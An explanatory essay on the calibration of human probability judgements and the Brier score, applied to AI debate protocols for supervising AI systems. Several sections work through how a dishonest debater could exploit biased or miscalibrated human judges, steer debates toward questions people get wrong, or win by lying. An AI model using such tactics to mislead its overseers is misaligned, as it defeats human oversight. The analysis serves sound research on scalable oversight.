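# Calibration of human probability judgements on the subclaims of an argument

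## What it means for a probability judgement to be calibrated

A person's probability judgements are calibrated when they match how often the judged statements turn out to be true. For example, 80% of the statements to which a calibrated person gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from meteorologists, who studied forecasts of rain, and psychologists, who mostly used general knowledge questions. Calibration has recently become relevant to AI safety because some proposals for supervising AI systems break an argument into smaller statements and rely on people's probability judgements of each one.

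Take an invented example. An investigator argues that a warehouse fire started in the electrical panel, and rests this conclusion on four subclaims, the smaller statements that together support it. A judge (here, somebody at the insurance company) reads the evidence and states a probability for each:

- The charring is deepest on the wall behind the panel: 0.9.
- The panel was carrying current when the fire started: 0.7.
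- Nobody had stored solvents in the room: 0.8.
- The circuit breaker failed to trip: 0.6.

Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to the subclaim about the current, and a maintenance log later shows that the subclaim is false because an electrician had disconnected the panel that morning. This doesn't make 0.7 a bad judgement, since a judge who says 0.7 expects about three in ten such subclaims to be false. A single outcome can contradict only a stated probability of 0 or 1. But Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, imagine a judge who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. Something is plainly wrong with that set of judgements, even though none of them is at fault by itself.

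The number of judgements needed to test calibration depends on how large an error one hopes to detect. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to ten subclaims and eight are true, that is only weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated judge would do that badly or worse about one time in four. If the judge assigns 0.9 to fifty subclaims and 38 are true, the chance of a calibrated judge doing that badly or worse is less than one in a hundred.

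These sums hold only for independent subclaims, and the subclaims of one argument are often not independent. If the investigator's photographs turn out to show a different building, several of the four subclaims fail together. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems on when a coherent judge, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, should expect to be calibrated. Such a judge should always expect it if they learn the outcome of every earlier case before judging the next. Without that feedback, they should expect it over a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. For example, if ten subclaims, each given a probability of 0.8, all rest on one laboratory report that is either sound or worthless, the share that is true will be 100% or 0%, never 80%, however sensible the 0.8 was. Measuring a judge's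 calibration on subclaims therefore requires judgements from many separate arguments.

### The calibration curve

To check calibration, one takes a finished series of forecasts, picks out the cases given a probability of about 0.80, and sees whether the event happened in about 80% of them (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*). Repeating this at every level of probability gives a calibration curve, also known as a reliability diagram. In the procedure described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, the experimenter collects many judgements on items whose answers are known or soon will be, sorts the judgements into categories by stated probability (0.60 to 0.69, say), works out the proportion of true items in each category, and plots the average stated probability in each category against that proportion. The following table does this with invented data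 for one judge and 200 subclaims.

| Stated probability | Number of subclaims | Number true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 |

On a graph with stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share true on the vertical, perfect calibration is the diagonal. This judge's points run from (0.1, 0.20) to (0.9, 0.76), along a line that is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it at 0.5. The judge is overconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities are too extreme. On this record, 0.9 should have been about 0.76 and 0.1 should have been 0.20. An underconfident judge's curve is steeper than the diagonal. Perhaps 85% of the subclaims given 0.7 are true, and perhaps 15% of those given 0.3. Lichtenstein and colleagues define overconfidence as too few propositions being true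 for the probability assigned. The two definitions agree above 0.5 but differ below it. A judge who says 0.1 when 20% of the subclaims are true is overconfident by the first definition, because 0.1 is a confident denial, but not by the second, because too many of the subclaims are true.

A curve can also miss the diagonal without any overconfidence in this sense. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published an early table of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It covers 85 forecasts of rain. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions with a forecast below 0.20, and on 10%, 29%, 40% and 50% of the occasions in the next four classes, which ran from 0.20–0.39 up to 0.80–1.00. In every class above the lowest, the forecasts put the chance of rain too high. Forecasts that rain was likely were far too confident, but forecasts between 0.20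 and 0.39 were not confident enough that the day would be dry. The main fault is a bias towards "yes", which shifts the whole curve downwards, whereas overconfidence tilts it.

When judges may state any probability, the shape of a calibration curve can depend on how their answers are grouped into categories. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal categories and got three drastically different diagrams, one of them with a sharp spike where a category held few forecasts. They propose an algorithm that merges neighbouring categories wherever the share of forecast events that occurred would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises, so that the data determine the categories. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would deviate by chance, though the band too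 assumes that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable.

Calibration is a property of an individual, but few people answer enough questions to give a stable curve, so researchers usually combine the answers of many. If they ask a large group only a few questions, one deceptive question can spoil the result. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people may get it wrong for the same reason, and the curve then reflects how deceptive the question is as much as how well calibrated the people are.

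### Two ways of asking

Researchers ask for probabilities in two main formats. In one, the judge sees a single statement, such as "absinthe is a precious stone", and gives the probability that it is true, from 0 to 1. In the other, the judge chooses between two answers (absinthe is a precious stone, or absinthe is a liqueur) and gives the probability that the chosen answer is right. This probability runs from 0.5 to 1, because a judge who put it below 0.5 should have chosen the other answer. Much of the laboratory work uses the choice format. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a study with 71 subjects, introduces the task by asking whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The subclaims of an argument naturally fit the single-statement format.

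One can convert single-statement answers into choices by treating an answer of 0.1 as choosing "false" with a confidence of 0.9. After this conversion, the table above has 90 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right (78%), and 80 answers at 0.7, of which 48 are right (60%). These figures still show overconfidence, but they hide any lean towards "yes" or "no". In Brier's table, confident forecasts of dry weather were right 93% of the time and confident forecasts of rain only half the time, and the conversion would average the two into one figure. A study in the choice format can therefore show that people are overconfident without showing whether they are too ready to accept a statement put in front of them, which is the error one would most want to know about in a judge of arguments.

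In principle, it should not matter whether the judge sees a statement or its denial. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a 2025 machine learning review, notes that when there are only two possible answers, the calibration curve for one contains all the information in the curve for the other. A point at (0.9, 0.76) for a statement becomes (0.1, 0.24) for its denial. With people, this holds only if the probabilities they give to the statement and its denial add up to 1.

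### The Brier score

A curve is a picture, and for comparing judges one wants a number. The usual one is the Brier score. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it in the modern form for events that either happen or do not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability for item $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the item is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. Suppose that in the warehouse case the subclaims about the charring and the solvents are true and the one about the current is false. The stated probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49. The score is their mean, 0.18, and nearly all of it comes from the false subclaim.

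A judge who says 0.5 every time always scores exactly 0.25, because the squared difference is the same whether a subclaim is true or false. Anybody can get that score without reading the evidence, and a judge who scores worse would have done better by saying 0.5 every time. Confident judges can easily score worse than this. Saying 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 when the subclaim is true and 0.81 when it is false, so a judge who says 0.9 every time beats 0.25 only if more than 70% of the subclaims are true.

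Always saying 0.5 earns a modern Brier score of 0.25, which is a lenient benchmark when most subclaims go the same way. Brier worked through ten forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. His original score adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern value. A forecaster who said 0.3 every day would have scored 0.42 (0.21 in the modern form) without distinguishing one day from another. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095). The score thus combines calibration with the ability to tell true from false, though the two can be measured separately. Brier designed it so that forecasters would have no reason to state anything except what they believed.

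### Why AI debate divides arguments

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to weigh everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali, because the dispute narrows to a statement that a person can assess.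 Later designs make the narrowing explicit by having a debater divide a claim into subclaims and then divide one of those again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large software change that narrows to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest. In some designs the judge then answers yes or no, and in others the judge gives something closer to a probability.

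### The probability of a settled fact

The library version in that example is already settled, just as the panel in the warehouse either was or was not carrying current. The judge's 0.7 therefore cannot be the chance of an outcome that is still undetermined.

On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) describes it as "a purely internal state", and no correct value exists in the world to compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that the orthodox form of this view requires only that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability and change in the right way with new evidence, so someone could be certain of an absurdity without breaking a rule. The rival view, which identifies probability with frequency, is too restrictive for a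 single event. There was only one fire, and in a class with one member the frequency is 0 or 1, so it cannot be 0.7.

In 1926 Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the subjective view, proposed a way to connect belief with frequency. If someone habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, he argued, the strength of that belief should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. Calibration applies the same test to a judge. The 0.7 expresses a belief about one panel in one building, but the judge habitually says 0.7 on evidence of about that strength, and we can count how often the claims given 0.7 turn out to be true. The result depends on which judgements are counted together. The same person may be calibrated about electrical faults and overconfident about witnesses, and a single curve for both would not accurately describe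 either. Someone must also eventually find out whether the claims were true. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the quality of an AI system's output can in theory be known, even when nobody can see it immediately.

Subclaims about mathematics and computer code raise a further difficulty, because their truth may follow from things the judge already knows. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a judge who gives a theorem a probability of 0.7 has broken them. Yet it is sensible for people to be uncertain about a theorem when they have not worked out a proof. *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes that, in such cases, a good reasoner gives high probabilities to statements that will eventually be proved, and low probabilities to those that will be refuted, well before the proof or refutation arrives.

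Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which the uncertainty is of this kind. A dishonest debater divides a false claim into $q$ subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has enough computation to find it. The debaters can then do no better than assign each subclaim a probability of $1/q$ of being false. With ten subclaims, each gets a probability of 0.9 of being true. Nine of the ten are true, so these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.09, far below 0.25. But because the probabilities are all equal, they don't help locate the false subclaim.

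## What debate protocols require of a judge's probabilities

In the example of ten subclaims with one hidden falsehood, the debaters stated the probabilities and no person judged anything. Every debate needs human judgement somewhere, and debate protocols (the rules for who says what and who wins) differ in where they use it. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater predicts how people would answer a question, and a sample of people can test the prediction. In prover-estimator debate, one AI assigns probabilities to another's subclaims, and a person answers only the last question.

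### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks that people could check step by step if they had enough time. Its example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement. In the mathematics, an oracle supplies these judgements. A stochastic oracle answers yes with some probability, independently each time, as if every question went to a freshly chosen rater.

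Debater A claims that the instructions lead to "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this. They go through the task in order:

1. Debater A states the probability that the answer at this step is yes, given the earlier answers on which it depends.
2. The debaters jointly generate a random number, which neither can steer, to settle the step. If A stated 0.75, the answer comes out as yes three times in four.
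3. Debater B either lets the step stand or challenges it, which ends the debate.
4. After a challenge, the verifier (a simple program that applies the rules) collects many human answers to that one question. A loses if the share of yes answers differs from the stated probability by 1/(4*d*) or more, and otherwise wins.
5. If B never challenges, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

Suppose A drops a caffeine study and states a probability of 3/4 that a rater would see a clear flaw in it. If B challenges, A wins if about three-quarters of the raters see the flaw. Even if A knew the flaw was real, A would lose by stating 0.99 if a quarter of the raters overlooked it.

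The number *d* depends on how sensitive the task is to small changes in the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a task *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a yes by at most δ on every question changes the probability of a final yes by less than *K*δ. A task that asks 100 questions and reports one of the answers at random has a *K* of about 1. A task that reports yes only if all 100 answers are yes can have a *K* of nearly 100. If the chance of a yes in this second task falls from 1 to 0.999 on every question, the chance of a final yes falls to about 0.905.

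The paper sets *d* to 150*K*. With *K* = 1, the tolerance 1/(4*d*) is 1/600, or about 0.0017, and the verifier needs 192*d*² ln 100 human answers, or about 20 million, for a single challenged question. With *K* = 10, the tolerance is 1/6,000 and the number of answers is about two billion. These figures give only a rough idea of scale, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved their theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using different constants, and they advise anyone in doubt to trust those. But a tolerance of 1/600 would require many answers whatever the constants. A survey of 100 raters, three-quarters of whom say yes, has a standard error of about 0.04, some 26 times the tolerance, and reducing the error enough would take hundreds of thousands of answers.

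In exchange, the number of human answers grows only with *K*², not with the length of the task. A review of ten thousand studies needs no more human answers than a review of ten if the two are equally sensitive.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is meant for arguments with a flaw that neither AI can find. In the July 2026 revision of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover begins by saying whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. Each round then has four steps:

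1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A rule agreed in advance, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are", turns these into a probability for the current claim. If this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover earns the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
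4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

At the end, a person answers yes or no to the last subclaim, and the prover receives

$$a\,(o-\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability, $o$ is 1 for a human yes and 0 for a no, and $a$ is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

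In the simplified account in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a judge makes the comparison in step 3, so the judge would need to be able to tell whether a set of probabilities is consistent. In the revision, the comparison is made by the agreed rule, and the person answers only the last question.

The estimator can win without finding the flaw. In the example of ten subclaims at 0.9, the prover cannot tell which one is false either, so it picks one and calls 0.9 too low. It gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Calling 0.9 too high also averages zero, because 0.9 is the fraction of the subclaims that are true.

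The estimator also needs the right probabilities for combinations of subclaims. The main claim requires all ten subclaims to be true, and the estimator knows that one is false, so it should give the main claim a probability of 0. If it treated the subclaims as independent, each with probability 0.9, it would get 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the prover could gain from the difference. The estimator avoids this by stating that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false. A person who gave ten separate probabilities could not express that. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, more than anybody would ask a judge to consider.

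### Stability and the size of the rewards

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is not too sensitive to small errors. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to be wrong. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 1/4 probability of being wrong and the majority is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong and no two fail together, the chain fails 20% of the time.

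This definition corrects an earlier one, which used the probability of each subclaim given the others and led to an error in the main theorem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, objected that the earlier version ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they lower the honest prover's payoff and make the debate less efficient. With ten necessary steps at each of two levels, the payoff is only 1/1,000, and the debate takes no less work than checking all hundred final steps. An honest estimator can still defeat an argument that is too unstable, so instability may make the protocol reject true claims but should not make it accept false ones.

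Several independent lines of evidence can make an argument more stable. Whether people can tell that evidence is independent is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate it with a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for one claim.

The rewards grow from round to round by a factor of ρ. With ρ = 4 and two rounds (*d* = 2), they are as follows.

| Stage | What the estimator's probability is compared with | Weight |
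|---|---|---|
| Opening | The prover's answer to the main claim | 1/64 |
| First round | What the subclaims imply for the main claim | 1/16 |
| Second round | What the next subclaims imply for the chosen one | 1/4 |
| Final check | The human answer to the last subclaim | 1 |

If both AIs are honest and know the answers, the prover earns 1/64 in the opening and nothing afterwards. In general, the honest payoff is 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

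Now suppose that the main claim and all the subclaims are true, but the estimator gives the main claim only 0.2. This lowers its loss in the opening by 0.8 × 1/64, or 0.0125, but adds at least 0.05 later. If it is then accurate about the subclaims, they imply a probability of 1, and the penalty for the gap of 0.8 is 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. To stay consistent, it has to understate the subclaims too, and because ρ is 4, at least one must be off by 0.2 or more. The prover picks that one. If the estimator is accurate in the second round, the penalty is 0.2 × 1/4, which is again 0.05. If it understates the next subclaims too, the last one is off by at least 0.05, and comparing it with the human answer adds that error to the loss at full weight.

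By the final check, an error of 0.8 about the main claim has shrunk to an error of 0.05 about one subclaim, so the human's answer has to be accurate enough to reveal an error that small.

### Truth, belief and votes

Doubly-efficient debate uses the share of people who say yes, and prover-estimator debate uses a yes-or-no answer that the theory assumes is correct. As written, neither protocol requires a probability from an individual judge. Calibration becomes an assumption only when an unsure person stands in for the oracle, because someone must then decide what that person's stated probability of, say, 0.7 represents.

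A subclaim's probability could represent the chance that the subclaim is true, one judge's belief that it is true, or the share of judges who would say yes. The invented cases below show how much these can differ. Each case has 100 judges, who say yes when their belief is above 0.5.

| Case | Chance that the subclaim is true | Judges' beliefs | Share who say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody leans slightly towards yes | 0.6 | All 0.6 | 1.00 |
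| The judges disagree | 0.6 | 60 at 0.9, 40 at 0.15 | 0.60 |
| The evidence misleads everybody | 0.2 | All 0.8 | 1.00 |

In the top row every judge is calibrated, yet a debater in doubly-efficient debate would have to state a probability close to 1 to survive a challenge, because the votes don't record the judges' doubt. The share of yes answers would equal 0.6 only if each judge in effect answered at random, saying yes six times in ten. In the middle row the share does match the chance that the subclaim is true, although no judge assigns it a probability of 0.6. In the bottom row the vote is unanimous but the subclaim is probably false.

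Replacing the sample of raters with one judge's stated probability would therefore change what doubly-efficient debate measures. It would also require implausible precision, since a judge who rounds to the nearest 0.05 can be off by 0.025, 15 times the tolerance for *K* = 1.

### What a biased answer is worth

In prover-estimator debate, a small bias at the final check can outweigh the reward for honesty. Suppose ρ = 4, *d* = 2, and the estimator gives the last subclaim a probability of 0.70, which matches how often such subclaims are true. A person standing in for the oracle reports 0.75. A prover who foresees this calls 0.70 too low and earns 0.05, about three times the honest payoff of 1/64 (roughly 0.016). The prover's average payoff is the same if judges answer yes or no and say yes to 75% of such subclaims.

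This does not always make dishonesty the better strategy. A prover that could reach an equally biased subclaim from either side would earn the 0.05 whichever answer it defended, and would still gain 1/64 by defending the true one. But false arguments may offer better opportunities to exploit a bias than true ones do, and if the difference is worth more than 1/64, the prover does better by lying. Each further round divides this margin by four, so with *d* = 4 a bias of 0.05 is worth about 50 times the reward for honesty.

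Bias in judges can also help a dishonest estimator. In the example above, the estimator understated a true claim by 0.8 and ended with a probability of 0.95 for a true subclaim. If judges say yes to only 95% of such subclaims, the estimator loses nothing on average in the final check and keeps the 0.0125 from the opening.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI research assistant. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect random human errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. This is plausible for stated probabilities, which can be too high or too low. But a yes-or-no answer to a true subclaim can be wrong only if it is no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, random slips on 5% of true subclaims lower the average answer from 1 to 0.95, just as a bias would. A majority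 vote of five judges who each slip independently 5% of the time would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, but voting would not correct a misconception the judges share.

### If the estimator predicts the judge

The estimator could respond to a biased judge by predicting the judge's answer instead of the truth. In the example, it would predict 0.75 and lose nothing at the final check. But the protocol would then train the AIs to agree with the judge. If judges' answers were biased but consistent with one another, the debate could settle on the biased answer without any sign of the error.

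Human probability judgements may not even be consistent. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, imagined people who always find cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. The prover can exploit this bias because it writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Steiner suspected that the estimator would lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by contradicting itself.

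Suppose the last subclaim can be worded cheerfully or gloomily, and both wordings mean the same as the claim before it. Judges say yes to the cheerful wording 80% of the time and to the gloomy one 60% of the time. The estimator has given the earlier claim 0.7. The prover calls this too low and uses the cheerful wording. If the estimator now says 0.8, it contradicts itself by 0.1 and loses 0.1 × 1/4, or 0.025. If it stays at 0.7, it loses 0.1 at the final check. Both losses exceed the honest payoff. If the estimator had started at 0.8, the prover would have called that too high and used the gloomy wording, for a gap of 0.2.

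In his reply, Irving described debate as a way of speeding up a much larger computation that follows every branch of an argument and asks people every final question. He offered no defence for the estimator. On his description, one can ask whether the full computation gives safe results, even when slightly perturbed, and whether training by debate reproduces them. Systematic human bias can make the full computation give bad results, which a perfectly working debate would then reproduce. Irving called this a big issue, though he thought better protocols might tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

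### Calibration on the subclaims a prover selects

A judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 subclaims, and 80 are true. Twenty are technical, and only 8 of those are true, compared with 72 of the other 80. The judge's 0.8 is far too high for the technical subclaims (40% true) and a little too low for the rest (90% true), but the errors cancel over the full set.

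They would also cancel for a prover that picked subclaims at random, but the prover can pick a technical one every time. If the estimator gives that subclaim an accurate 0.4 and the judge's 0.8 is the final answer, the prover calls 0.4 too low and earns 0.4, more than 25 times the honest payoff in the two-round example. If the judge's probabilities instead replaced the estimator's and an accurate oracle gave the final answer, the prover would call 0.8 too high and again earn 0.4 on average.

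The estimator therefore needs probabilities that hold up on whatever subclaims the prover selects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a version of outcome indistinguishability, a notion that they take from work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2021. For a single subclaim $x$ with stated probability $h(x)$, it requires that

$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,z_{\text{true}},h(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,z_{\text{drawn}},h(x))\big]\;\right|<\delta$$

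for every test $f$ in some class. Here $z_{\text{true}}$ is the correct answer, $z_{\text{drawn}}$ is a random answer that comes out as yes with probability $h(x)$, and $f$ gives a number between −1 and 1. If the two averages are close for every test, nobody who uses those tests can tell the true answers from random ones drawn with the stated probabilities.

One test gives 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. It averages 0.80 both on the true answers to the 100 subclaims and on answers drawn from the judge's probabilities, so the judge passes. A second test gives 1 only when the subclaim is technical and the answer is yes. It averages 0.08 on the true answers, because 8 of the 100 subclaims are both technical and true, but 0.16 on the drawn answers, because 80% of the 20 technical subclaims come out as yes. The two averages differ by 0.08, so the judge fails for any δ of 0.08 or less.

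The estimator only needs to pass tests that can be computed efficiently with the prover's help, since a prover cannot exploit a pattern that it cannot detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities exist by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers, finding a test they fail, adjusting them to pass it, and repeating. They point out that nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves only that an estimator of limited size could pass the tests. There is no such proof for a human judge, and a judge who is well calibrated on a broad set of questions may still be miscalibrated on some kinds of question that a trained prover would find.

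*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that takes the choice away from the prover and in which nobody states a probability of truth. The first debater divides the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second either shows that the division is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. For example, if two-thirds of the papers in a field supposedly support a claim but at most half of them do, then at least a quarter of the supposed supporters don't support it, and a random pick among them finds one of these at least a quarter of the time. After *d* rounds a person judges the last subclaim, and the chance of having caught a lie is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

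This guarantee holds for each individual question, while that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many. But Li and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no without error, and repeating the debate makes errors matter more. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, each debate catches a liar with a probability of at least 1/16, so catching one with 95% probability can take 47 debates. If one failed check is enough to lose, and judges independently reject 5% of true subclaims, an honest debater passes all 47 checks only about 9% of the time.

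### Limiting systematic error

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether doubly-efficient debate could work with an oracle that is wrong about some questions. Geoffrey Irving, writing for the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a partial answer in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The debater attacking a claim may then choose up to that fraction of the questions and change the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that still holds under any such set of errors. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

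The fraction of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions one counts. Suppose that people give wrong answers to 1% of the questions they normally meet, and that trained debaters steer half of all debates into that 1%. Judges would then get half of their questions wrong. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions from the one that debate produces, and notes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety. One can observe the questions that trained debaters produce, but one still has to assume how often people get them wrong.

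The rule may also give the attacker too much freedom. A commenter on the post pointed out that the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions. In a debate about a single drug, for example, the attacker might be able to rewrite every answer relevant to it.

Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased. They also propose testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where answers can be checked, and looking for known biases elsewhere. They acknowledge that judges who do well in mathematics may not do well in other fields, that some biases may be unknown, and that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. In their design, an AI trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates. This adds another source of error, because the AI's answers could differ from the judges' even if the judges were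 accurate.

Setting ε raises a similar difficulty. In another comment on Irving's post, a reader asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. This would help only where those teams are more accurate. Another suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then reduce it slightly. That would show how much error debate can tolerate, but not how often people are wrong.

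## Calibration and resolution as separate parts of a score

The judge who gave 0.8 to all 100 subclaims was calibrated overall but failed to notice that the technical ones were usually false. The Brier score reflects both facts, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

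Here $p_k$ is one of the probabilities the judge uses, $n_k$ is the number of subclaims that receive it, and $\bar o_k$ is the share of those that are true. The total number of subclaims is $N$, and $\bar o$ is the share of all subclaims that are true.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the share of subclaims given that probability that turn out true. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all subclaims that are true. It is zero if subclaims are true equally often at every stated probability, so that those given 0.9 are true as often as those given 0.3. Its maximum is the outcome variance, which it reaches when the subclaims given any one probability are all true or all false. The outcome variance depends on the subclaims, not the judge, and is largest, at 0.25, when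 half of them are true.

In an invented set of 100 subclaims, 70 are true, so the outcome variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Judge A gives every subclaim a probability of 0.7. Judge B gives 0.95 to 60 subclaims, of which 54 are true, and 0.3 to the other 40, of which 16 are true. B's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0055, and the resolution is 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.06. Judge C gives 0.2 to all the true subclaims and 0.7 to all the false ones.

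| Judge | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.0055 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1555 |
| C | 0.595 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.595 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but A's probabilities don't help the reader tell which subclaims are true. A still scores better than a judge who always says 0.5, because A knows that about 70% of such subclaims are true.

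Judge C copies an imaginary stock-market analyst from *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982). Prices always rise when this analyst puts the chance of a rise at 20%, and never rise when the analyst puts it at 70%. An investor who noticed the pattern could make a fortune, whereas a perfectly calibrated analyst who used the same two numbers would be much less useful. Resolution ignores direction, so only the calibration error shows that C's numbers are the wrong way round.

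Raw Brier scores can mislead when judges have seen different sets of subclaims, because the outcome variance differs from one set to another. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians with scores of 0.13 and 0.23. Only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's, so the outcome variances are 0.09 and 0.2475. The first has the better (lower) score but did worse than somebody who said 10% for every patient, while the second did better than somebody who always said 45%.

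### Relabelling a judge's probabilities

Siegert's short derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the parts easier to interpret. It replaces each stated probability with the share of true subclaims among those given that probability. The calibration error is the amount by which this replacement lowers the Brier score. The resolution is how much lower the new score is than the score of a judge who always states the overall share of true subclaims. For Judge B, 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.3 becomes 0.40, so the score falls from 0.1555 to 0.15. B's resolution is the difference between 0.15 and Judge A's score of 0.21, which is 0.06.

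Relabelling cannot add resolution. Any rule that changes Judge A's 0.7 changes it in the same way for all 100 subclaims. Getting B's score below 0.15 would take information about the subclaims themselves, to separate the 54 true ones from the six false ones among those given 0.95, or the true from the false among those given 0.3.

Yates thought that psychologists had concentrated too much on calibration and too little on resolution, which he considered the more fundamental skill. He cited Frederick Sanders's work on weather forecasts, which found that calibration error typically made up only a small part of the score. Forecasts four days ahead were worse than forecasts one day ahead largely because their resolution was lower. Yates also described a training experiment in which feedback generally improved people's calibration but left their resolution about the same. The trainers had apparently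 explained resolution scores poorly, if at all, but Yates doubted that feedback alone could improve resolution much, because judges would have to use different evidence or use the same evidence differently.

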